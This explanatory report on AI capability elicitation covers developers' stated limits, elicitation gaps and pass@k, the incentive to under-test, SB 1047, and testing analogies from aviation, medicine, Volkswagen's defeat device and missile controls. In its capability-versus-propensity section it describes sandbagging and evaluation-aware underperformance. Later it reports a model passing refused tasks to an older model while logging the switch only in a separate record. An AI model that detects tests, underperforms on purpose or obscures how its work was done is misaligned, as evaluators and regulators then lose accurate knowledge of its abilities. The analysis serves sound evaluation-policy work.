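# Requiring AI developers to demonstrate the maximum performance of their systems

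## What does it mean to demonstrate a system's maximum performance?

Demonstrating an AI system's maximum performance means running tests that push it as far as a given set of resources allows and recording the results. Regulators are interested because the companies that build the most capable systems also publish statements about what those systems cannot do, and because an ordinary user often gets much less out of a system than a determined one could. A *claimed limit* is a developer's statement that its system cannot do something, or cannot do it above a certain level. A *structured trial* is a way to test such a claim instead of taking it on trust. The tester sets the task, permitted methods, budget and scoring beforehand, then tries to find out how well the system can perform when pushed.

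The systems at issue are mostly *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. EU law regulates these as models "with systemic risk". According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the current threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training.

### Why one system has many scores

A trained language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for using them. The developer adjusts the parameters during training and then keeps them fixed. Given some text, the model computes a score for every word or word-piece that could come next. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that this is all the model itself does. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a word or word-piece (usually with some randomness),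 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Every test score therefore depends on both the model's parameters and the setup around them, and people choose most of that setup. Clearer instructions improve performance, and so does a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. A tester can also vary *test-time compute*, the computing used while a model works on a task rather than during training, for example by allowing a hundred attempts instead of one. Someone with the right access can even change the parameters by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

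Most of these methods appear in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body. They can make a big difference. In one AISI study, success on software tasks rose by about 25 percent when the token budget (a token is one word-piece) went from one million to ten million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

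Published results often omit the settings used in testing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. The paper argues that a capability claim without its settings is a claim about one test configuration. That seems right, and it applies to a developer's safety report as much as to a journal article.

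Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence (the underlying ability) from performance (how the ability shows on one occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the question's wording, which makes her failure evidence about the question as well as her ability.

### Claimed, observed, attainable

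Suppose a developer states that its model cannot break into a certain kind of server. A tester runs the model against 100 practice servers, and it breaks into 12. A better-funded team, with a better scaffold and a month to work, gets the model to break into 60, and nobody with the same resources could do better. The claimed limit is zero, the observed performance in the first test is 12%, and the attainable performance with the second team's resources is 60%.

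*Attainable performance* is the best result anyone could get from a system within a stated budget and set of methods. Let M be the set of permitted methods, where one "method" covers everything from the wording of the instructions to any fine-tuning, and let B be the budget. Then:

A(B, M) = the highest E[score(m)] over all methods m in M with cost(m) ≤ B

E[score(m)] is the expected score, the average over many runs, so one lucky run does not count. The *elicitation gap* is A(B, M) minus the score observed in the test. In the server example, the gap is 48 percentage points.

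Only one side of that subtraction can be measured directly. A tester can run a method and average its scores, but cannot run every method, so a sound result gives a lower bound on A but no upper bound. A result can also be too high. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen all of these vases before and memorised the labels. Similarly, if a model's training data included the test questions, its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

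We also need to specify whether cost(m) includes development time. If a team spends six months finding a good scaffold, cost(m) includes those six months for that team. A second team may be able to download the scaffold, and its cost(m) would then leave them out.

*Elicitation* is the technical work of bringing out the best performance a trained model can give. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains testing duties, and developers can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary describes elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities (along with its tendencies and effects), so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The word "likely" means that testers must judge what people will probably get out of the model, which is more tractable than finding everything it could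 conceivably produce. But the entry does not specify who those people are or what budget they have.

### Why the budget and the actor have to be named

If the number of attempts is unlimited, every system has the same maximum performance. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each word-piece at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text at all, including a correct proof or a working piece of malware. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, it would need around 10^50 attempts to produce a particular answer ten word-pieces long. Real language models have the same property in a milder form. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, note that in theory a language model gives every valid output a non-zero probability, "so any answer could eventually be produced". They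 therefore count a question as within a model's reach only if the model's chance of success in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which in effect limits the number of attempts.

The methods a team may use also need a limit. With unlimited fine-tuning, a team could replace the model's abilities entirely, and the trial would then measure the team's abilities instead of the model's.

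Performance sometimes levels off as a model uses more test-time compute, and the plateau could then serve as the maximum. But Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving well past the most test-time compute they used on any task in training, and that this makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder. If testers stop while performance is still rising, their result reflects their compute budget as much as the model's ability.

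In practice, the choice of budget and methods depends on whose performance matters. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their computing resources and their expertise in the subject itself, which affects whether they can write a good prompt or judge the answer. An ordinary user has a subscription and a few hours. A skilled criminal group might have custom scaffolds, paid specialists and more time. A state could have all of that at a larger scale, and perhaps a stolen copy of the parameters, which would let it fine-tune a model that the developer offers to the public only through a website. Actors therefore differ in M as well as in B, and a larger budget does not always give them access to the methods they lack.

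An actor can be specified quite precisely. For protecting models against attack, the EU Code describes a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the target. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, instead describes tests in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without a model, and the testers compare their success rates. The same model could produce very different results in trials with these two groups, and both results could be correct.

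### One task, fifty attempts

Take a system that solves a certain task in 5% of single attempts, and suppose a checker can recognise a correct answer when it sees one. The standard measure here is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

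With p = 0.05 this gives 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Which of these is "the capability"?

Machine-learning researchers tend to treat the larger numbers as a system's maximum performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with rewards, describes pass@1 as reliability and pass@k as capability. Harding and Sharadin would disagree, since on their account a system can do something only if it does it reliably, and a 5% success rate is not reliable. They do accept that the reliability required depends on the ability, and that a single success may be worrying for some harmful abilities.

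Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify whether the user can tell good answers from bad. If a model succeeds on 5% of single attempts, someone who can run fifty attempts and discard the failures will succeed 92% of the time. Attackers on computer systems can often do this, because they can see whether an exploit worked. Someone who has to act on a single answer without being able to check it succeeds only 5% of the time. Taking the most common of fifty answers may not help, since the right answer turns up only two or three times. And where each failure uses up rare material or alerts a defender, the number of attempts, k, may be small however rich the actor is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) presents a stricter measure, pass^k, alongside the other two. It is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for ten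 attempts at 5% is about one in ten trillion. Pass^k matters to a company that wants to automate its billing, but usually not to a regulator worried about misuse.

The formula has a trap in it. A 5% score on a set of tasks might mean that the system has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 95. In the first case fifty attempts bring the score to 92%. In the second they leave it at 5%. Milletarì and Kundu's framework keeps these two kinds of variation apart, and a tester can only do so by running each task many times. The usual procedure, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues' paper on the code-writing model Codex, is to draw n attempts at a task, count the c that succeed, and compute the chance that a random k of the n would include a success:

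1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 successes in 200 attempts the estimate for k = 10 comes to about 41%.

Attainable performance can be higher than even pass@50, which varies only the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt costs €2 and the budget is €100. Fifty plain attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. If €60 of work on the instructions would raise p from 5% to 20%, the remaining €40 would buy twenty attempts, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8^20, or nearly 99%. Relative to a test that made one attempt and reported 5%, the elicitation gap at €100 would be at least 94 points.

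Further training can also improve one measure of performance without improving another. Kim and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. The smaller model's single-attempt accuracy on test questions rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but its pass@k did not improve for large k. The trained version never solved some questions that the original had solved a few times in 256 attempts. Someone who can make 256 attempts and check the answers might therefore do better with the original, even though the trained version is better for a single attempt. This matters when deciding which versions to test, because a "model" in the EU Code's sense can have many, with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards.

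Some published measures have a choice of this kind built in. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, the non-profit evaluator that developed the measure, still uses it, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR takes a model's average success rate on each task, fits a curve of success against human task length, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% (Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). METR has also published horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Witkin's larger complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which changing the percentage would not fix.

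### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capabilities are what it can do when someone tries to draw out its best performance, while its propensities are what it tends to do without such effort. The EU Code lists the two separately as sources of risk. Skill at cyber-attacks is a capability, and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways is a propensity. Measuring a maximum makes sense for capabilities. For propensities, a regulator would normally want to know how often a behaviour occurs under realistic conditions. Heavy elicitation would spoil that measurement, because misbehaviour after a week of fine-tuning towards it is little evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves.

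The two are most easily confused when a model refuses a request. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, so a model that has weapons knowledge may still score zero on a test of it. Harding and Sharadin's definition works well here because it says, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'", where trying means only that the task is the best explanation of the output. A refusal doesn't count as trying, so a tester following their protocol would discard it instead of recording a failure. The more practical remedy is to test a *helpful-only version* of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

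*Sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance in a test, is harder to rule out because it looks like genuine failure. Developers can sandbag by testing lazily or with a weak configuration, and models can sandbag too. A model could do this more easily if it had *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested. The EU Code's definition of deception includes the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

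Testers never fully know the elicitation gap, so a cautious regulator or developer leaves a *safety margin* between the measured result and the level it treats as dangerous. The margin allows for error and for later improvement in methods. If the dangerous level is 50% and the system scores 40% in a trial, whether the ten-point margin is enough depends on how hard the testers tried to raise the score.

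## Why not rely on the limits that developers state?

Regulators save a lot of work by trusting the limits that developers state, and they have some good reasons to do so. A developer knows how it trained the model, owns the computers needed to test it, and can run a helpful-only version without anyone's permission. It also makes money from what the model can do, so it has a commercial reason to find as much ability as possible. If it lies about what it found, it risks fines and lawsuits.

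OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, shows how much knowledge and computing power can matter. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used web browser and an operating-system kernel, the core of the system, using its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke the kernel's defences within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, ran Astra on 226 challenges with real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 but never got into a fully hardened target. The comparison is loose because the targets differed, but a regulator with only Irregular's results would have thought Astra weaker than OpenAI knew it to be.

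OpenAI also announced on 7 August 2026, four weeks before the release, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model meets the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety policy if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Any argument against relying on developers' stated limits has to account for the fact that OpenAI looked for this risk and promptly disclosed what it found.

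### What a developer gains by not looking

OpenAI's worrying findings about Astra led to expensive precautions. The company says it encrypted the model's stored versions, paused work that did not meet the new rules, and restricted the model's use even among its own staff. It also extended its monitoring to outside customers at "significant compute cost", and at first gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity work. If OpenAI had tested less and found less, it could have avoided much of this.

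The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit has outside experts grade nine AI companies, points out that developers control both the design of dangerous-capability tests and the disclosure of results. They therefore have a reason to under-report alarming findings or to choose lenient conditions. A busy team can also understate a model's maximum performance without deliberately holding back, by stopping once the model has failed.

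These invented numbers illustrate the developer's incentive. Suppose another week of elicitation would cost €200,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, after which delay and safeguards would cost the developer €50 million. On average, the week costs the developer €5.2 million. Suppose also that if nobody notices the ability, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to do €10 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay €500 million. If safeguards would prevent the damage, the week saves €10 million on average (10% × 1% × €10 billion), but only €500,000 of that is the developer's money. The week is therefore worth it for society but not for the developer. If the week instead had a 10% chance of revealing a saleable ability that would earn €50 million, the developer would gain €4.8 million on average and would have reason to do the work without being required to.

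The example leaves out reputation and the consciences of staff, and the Astra announcement suggests that these have some effect. Penalties for false statements help less than one might expect, because "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is true whether the team looked for a month or an afternoon.

Developers do work hard to get high scores on skills they can sell. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%. OpenAI had used more test-time compute, a different version of the model and a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure was probably closer to the maximum than Epoch's. OpenAI also advertised Astra with high scores. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on FrontierMath's hardest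 tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

Hacking is a dangerous ability that some legitimate customers want. OpenAI also advertised Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, although the public version of Astra will not build such attacks. Companies that defend networks will pay for this skill, and OpenAI has a programme for giving them access. The August announcement is therefore weaker evidence about abilities with no market. For instance, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tests whether models can help someone get a dangerous DNA order past a supplier's screening. Hardly any legitimate customer wants that help, so sales staff will have no reason to question a low score.

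How much a dangerous finding harms a developer also depends on what the developer has promised to do about it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system weakening before governments have a durable replacement. A developer has less reason to avoid a finding that no longer forces it to stop, but such a finding also protects people less.

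### What developers disclose about their methods

Most large developers have promised to test their models thoroughly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, seven of which commit to full elicitation, though the details vary. Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning a model to improve the skill being tested, while OpenAI's mentions fine-tuning for cases where the company will release the model's parameters. Amazon promises tests that find the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities, but OpenAI's policy more accurately treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

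Other companies made similar commitments. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) found that for most of the safety measures in a draft of the EU's Code, at least five companies' documents contained relevant passages.

Companies often disclose little about how they tried to elicit their models' best performance. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reviewed what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods in some detail. Google DeepMind, for example, reported allowing 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI listed custom training, scaffolds and prompting, but did not specify which tests used which. The review recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

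By the July 2026 edition, which added the French company Mistral, Meta had joined the first group. Meta reported making up to 30 attempts per problem on one hacking test and using helpful-only versions for chemical and biological tests. The Future of Life Institute's record has a single line for xAI, about helpful-only versions, and has nothing for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Counting xAI, five of nine companies had disclosed something, up from three of eight before.

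Even the fuller entries do not mention fine-tuning a model to make it better at a hazardous task, although the EU Code lists fine-tuning among its examples of elicitation. The Institute also found no mention of independent experts reviewing any of the nine companies' own dangerous-capability tests. A company may have done this work without reporting it, but an outsider cannot tell a company that tested thoroughly and reported little from one that barely tested.

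AI developers' overall disclosure has not clearly improved. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. The researchers also changed their criteria and added companies, so disclosure may have declined less than the scores did.

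The best system cards of autumn 2026 are much more informative. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, for example, covers a helpful-only version of the model in a test of automated influence campaigns. But in the Astra card, OpenAI again describes its results as a lower bound, so it gives regulators no statement of Astra's limits to rely on.

The Astra card also shows how much a score can depend on how refusals are counted. One test had 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra refused many of them and scored 63.3%, well under the expert benchmark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one in its risk rating. A less careful developer could have published only the 63.3% without writing anything false.

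Another result in the card suggests that a low score can understate a model's ability. OpenAI gave Astra five candidate proteins at a time, only one of which bound to its target, and asked which did. Astra scored 0.0%, against a danger threshold of 30%. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%. Astra had no indication that there was only one right answer, so the zero probably reflects its approach to the question as much as its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test software.

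### When outsiders got more

To show that a developer understated a model's ability, one needs two scores for the same model on the same task, one from the developer and one from somebody else. For example, when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a score of 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the system has to work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids from a few examples. Weeks later, a small company called Poetiq reached 54% with the same model, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified the result. Poetiq left the model's parameters unchanged but built a scaffold that made it propose a solution, check it and revise it, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Google had also reported 45.1% for Deep Think, a slower mode that uses more computing, so Poetiq's score was only about 9 percentage points above Google's best.

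Google had a commercial reason to show that skill at its best. An older case involves a hazardous skill. In 2024 Meta published tests of whether language models could find and exploit flaws in software, and concluded that they were poor at it. The best score on the tests involving memory errors called buffer overflows was 0.05 out of 1. Google's security researchers then repeated the tests in a project called Naptime, giving the models a debugger, a code browser, room to reason and several attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. On a harder group of tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The case shows a major developer publishing a limit that better tools removed within months, although Meta was describing language models in general rather than understating its own product.

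In both cases, the first testers used a reasonable setup and reported what they got, so neither case suggests dishonesty. Readers are misled when they conclude from a score of 5% that the model cannot do the task, and they are more likely to draw that conclusion when the figure comes from the company that built the model.

Developers and outside testers sometimes get similar results. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 questions that SecureBio had developed about fixing failed virology experiments, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. It reported a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio's own test of a pre-release version gave 57.8%, with refusals excluded. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's results gives about 60%, and with 322 questions a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. This agreement is reassuring about OpenAI's honesty and competence, but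 less informative about how well the model could perform, because both teams put the same questions to closely related versions of it. A clever scaffold can also add less on a fixed quiz than on a week-long hacking task.

Outsiders would make more such comparisons if it were easier to do so. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators running a test of long tasks found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The system passed these to an older model partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed the foundation's secret questions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers with early access need its approval to publish pre-release results, and that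 their longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. Most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and these obstacles are probably part of the reason.

### SB 1047 and the limited duty exemption

California's legislature considered giving legal force to the limits developers claim for their models. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. The bill applied to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's current threshold, or that performed as well as such models. Early drafts exempted a developer from most of these duties if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability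 or came close to having one. The drafters first called this exemption a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption".

As written, the standard was demanding. Hazardous capabilities included serious help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to leave a reasonable safety margin and allow for later modification, including further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. A developer could claim the exemption before training, if the new model would perform worse than one that plainly lacked such abilities, or after training, on the basis of tests. Either way, it had to certify the claim to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

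Open-source developers and technology investors objected that nobody could honestly sign such a certificate. A developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, and once it publishes the parameters, it can't foresee everything others will do with them. The bill's supporters replied that "reasonably exclude" requires much less than proof. Much of this disagreement arose because the drafts listed the kinds of modification to allow for but gave no budget, so nobody could say how much a developer had to rule out.

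The incentive problem got less attention but seems at least as serious. The developer assessed its own system and stood to gain a great deal from finding no hazardous capability. The threat of a perjury charge would deter a developer from lying about its tests, but it would do much less to make the developer run difficult ones.

Legislators removed the exemption in the summer of 2024 and passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The bill's successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities, and has no exemption for models that a developer certifies as safe.

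## How do other industries make manufacturers show the extremes of a product?

Authorities that oversee aircraft, medicines, cars and missile exports all have rules about what a product can do at its extremes. In the first three industries, manufacturers usually run the tests themselves, as AI developers do, but a public authority decides or approves the test conditions. Aviation is the most common comparison, and Anthropic has proposed aviation-style testing for AI.

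### Aircraft: ninety seconds and half the exits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, require manufacturers to show that a full load of people can leave an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats within 90 seconds. The manufacturer fills the aircraft with volunteers and lets them use only half the exits. EASA requires near-darkness outside and bags and blankets scattered in the aisles. At least 40% of the passengers must be women, and at least 35% must be over 50. Nobody may rehearse or have taken part in a similar test in the previous six months.

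Most precautions against cheating limit what participants know. The FAA's guidance document *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) recommends hiding which exits will work. If equipment outside would give this away, passengers should board through a tunnel. The manufacturer should also fit slides at the blocked exits, and may need a camera at every exit. The test starts without warning, when the ground power stops and the cabin lights go out. The FAA approves the plan in advance, places observers and picks the crew from a larger pool. If safety staff on the ground speed up the evacuation, the FAA can add time to the result or reject it.

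A manufacturer that fails an evacuation test should find and fix the cause before trying again with different people. Or the FAA may approve fewer seats. If the manufacturer wanted 440 seats and only 420 passengers got out in time, the FAA could approve up to 420.

The evacuation test is hard, but it doesn't represent the worst case. The FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (2004) describes it as a consistent benchmark, not a demonstration that everyone could escape in every conceivable emergency. One commenter on the draft wanted manufacturers to use the slowest combination of exits. The FAA declined because this would have created a stricter standard than the one it was revising.

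Critics think the benchmark no longer reflects real passengers. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tammy Baldwin complained in May 2026 that airlines rarely, if ever, complete real evacuations in 90 seconds (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth and Baldwin Urge FAA to Review How Reduced Crew Size Impacts*, 2026). Congress had wanted a study of the standards by May 2025, but it was still unfinished. After a committee reviewed more than 290 real evacuations, the FAA (2022) concluded that the overall level of safety was very high. The senators and the FAA could both be right, since a slow evacuation can still save everyone if no fire reaches the cabin.

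Full evacuation tests cost $1 million to $2 million each, and 269 of the 5,797 participants in 19 tests between 1972 and 1991 were injured, including one who was paralyzed. The FAA therefore accepts calculations instead when there is enough data from earlier tests, and Boeing certified its 787 this way. Engineers can calculate the result because they can measure parts of an evacuation separately. For example, with 440 passengers and four usable exits, 110 people have to leave through each exit in 90 seconds, or about 1.2 per second. A manufacturer that leaves relevant test data out of its calculation should explain why and get the FAA's agreement.

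Structural tests push an aircraft beyond the "limit load", the greatest load its designers expect in service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to hold 1.5 times the limit load for at least three seconds without failing. In a 2006 test, the wing of the Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, and Airbus had to strengthen it.

### Medicines: above the dose, and up to the label

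The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen it, which occasionally causes a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. Even among drugs that regulators withdrew for this reason, the disturbance often affected fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, so it would probably not appear in a trial with a few thousand patients. Regulators therefore check whether a drug lengthens the QT interval.

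The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), guidance from the US medicines regulator, introduced a dedicated study of whether a drug lengthens the QT interval. The manufacturer pays for and runs the study. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, a typical design compares at least four treatments: a placebo, the normal dose, a higher dose, and a different drug known to lengthen the interval. The study has to rule out an increase of more than 10 milliseconds, allowing for statistical error. The higher dose matters because some patients end up with unusually high levels of a drug in their blood, for example when their kidneys work poorly.

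The fourth treatment, called a positive control, is a drug known to have the effect, and it protects against a careless study. If the researchers cannot detect the effect of that drug, their failure to find an effect from the new drug is little evidence that it has none.

A good result can also be insufficient because the trial did not test a high enough dose. ICH, the international body that drafts common standards for testing medicines, gives the example of a drug with a normal dose of 50 mg a day. A single dose of 250 mg lengthens the QT interval by only 3.3 milliseconds, with an upper bound of 4.5. But that dose produces 1.8 times the highest exposure expected in patients, and the study needed to reach 2 times. The manufacturer therefore has to provide laboratory evidence as well.

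For skin products, the FDA uses a different extreme, which is the most that a product's directions allow people to apply. In a "maximal usage trial", volunteers apply that amount and researchers measure how much gets into the blood. In an FDA study of sunscreens, volunteers covered three-quarters of their bodies four times a day for four days. *FDA Finalizes Maximal Usage Trials Guidance for Topical OTC Drugs* (Mezher, 2019) reports that all four active ingredients entered the bloodstream. This result was a reason for more tests, but it did not prove harm. The FDA's guidance on these trials is not binding, and the agency will consider other methods that satisfy the law.

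The sunscreen trial covers heavy users who follow the directions, while the heart study also covers people whose exposure goes well beyond what the manufacturer intended.

### Cars: software that detected the test

Car manufacturers have to show that a car's exhaust stays within legal limits while the car follows a set driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. The manufacturers do most of this testing, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of it. The driving pattern is public, which makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise.

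Volkswagen sold diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that detected emissions tests. The software used signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. During a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

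The law already banned such software, known as a "defeat device", but Volkswagen used it anyway and the official test did not detect it.

Independent researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the researchers' analysis led the regulators to the software. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

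A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers in a letter that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own testing, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). It would also stop relying only on laboratory tests, as NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports. The EU had been preparing a road test and made it compulsory for new car models from September 2017.

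### Missiles: the distance a system could fly

Missile export controls rely on a definition of maximum range rather than a trial. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, and its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance the system can travel, given its design and a full load of fuel, regardless of operational restrictions or the reach of its radio link. For a drone, this is the distance of a one-way flight with no wind, on the most fuel-efficient flight profile.

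Range under the export rules can differ a lot from what people in the industry mean by range. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that drone operators usually quote the distance a drone can fly out and still return safely. A drone that can fly out 200 km and return has a range of roughly 400 km under the export rules.

The MTCR originally left the term undefined, so it was unclear whether the rules covered some missiles. Cruise missiles were a particular problem because owners could modify them fairly easily, according to the Arms Control Association. Governments also have to consider whether a buyer could trade payload for distance. A missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km therefore still falls into the strictest category if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km.

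Even when a definition is clear, governments can still choose how strictly to apply the rules. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the US began treating some drones slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less restricted category in July 2020, partly to sell more of them, even though their range had not changed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all four industries, the product is fixed when the authority assesses it, physics or biology limits what it can do, and the parties agree on a procedure for finding the extreme. Passengers, for example, are not going to discover a much faster way to empty an airliner after it has been assessed. An AI model's parameters can be just as fixed as an aircraft's doors, but the methods for using them keep improving, and outsiders can improve those methods without the developer's help, as Google's Naptime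 project did on Meta's hacking tests.

The extremes of products in older industries also change somewhat over time. In 1965 the FAA first required airlines to show that they could evacuate an aircraft within 120 seconds, and in 1967 it cut the limit to 90, largely because escape slides had improved. But that improvement required new equipment on the aircraft, which a regulator can inspect. An AI system's performance can improve because of a better prompt or scaffold, which may be on a stranger's laptop where the regulator can't see it.

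The lack of a good theory is at least as serious a problem. An engineer can calculate an upper limit on a missile's range from its fuel, weight and engine, but nobody can calculate from a model's parameters the best score it could get on a hacking task. Estimates of a model's maximum performance therefore have to rely on trials, which give only a lower bound.

AI models can also perform an open-ended range of tasks, whereas an evacuation test or a QT study measures one thing. Drugs pose a similar problem, because they can harm people in many ways and regulators test for the harms they know about. Regulators would have to do the same with AI, by choosing particular hazards and accepting that a trial will miss abilities nobody thought to look for.

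Aviation is also a poor match for AI because the manufacturers' incentives differ. Airbus wants its wing to be strong and its cabin to empty quickly, so it has good reason to push for the best possible test result. An AI developer may prefer a low score in a test of dangerous capabilities, just as Volkswagen wanted low readings in emissions tests and a drug company hopes its drug doesn't prolong the QT interval. The safeguards worth borrowing therefore come mostly from industries where the manufacturer wants a low result.

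### What carries over

The power to set test conditions is the one that transfers best to AI. A regulator that can approve the test plan, watch the trial and reject the result does not need to own a laboratory or employ every tester. A rejection must also have serious consequences for the manufacturer, as the Volkswagen case showed.

A trial based on the missile definition would ignore operational restrictions, meaning those that someone could remove or get around. For an AI model, these include the developer's usage rules, its limits on the number of requests and the model's training to refuse, so the trial would test a helpful-only version. This is the right approach if the worry is that someone will steal the model, but it would overstate what an ordinary customer could do through the developer's website.

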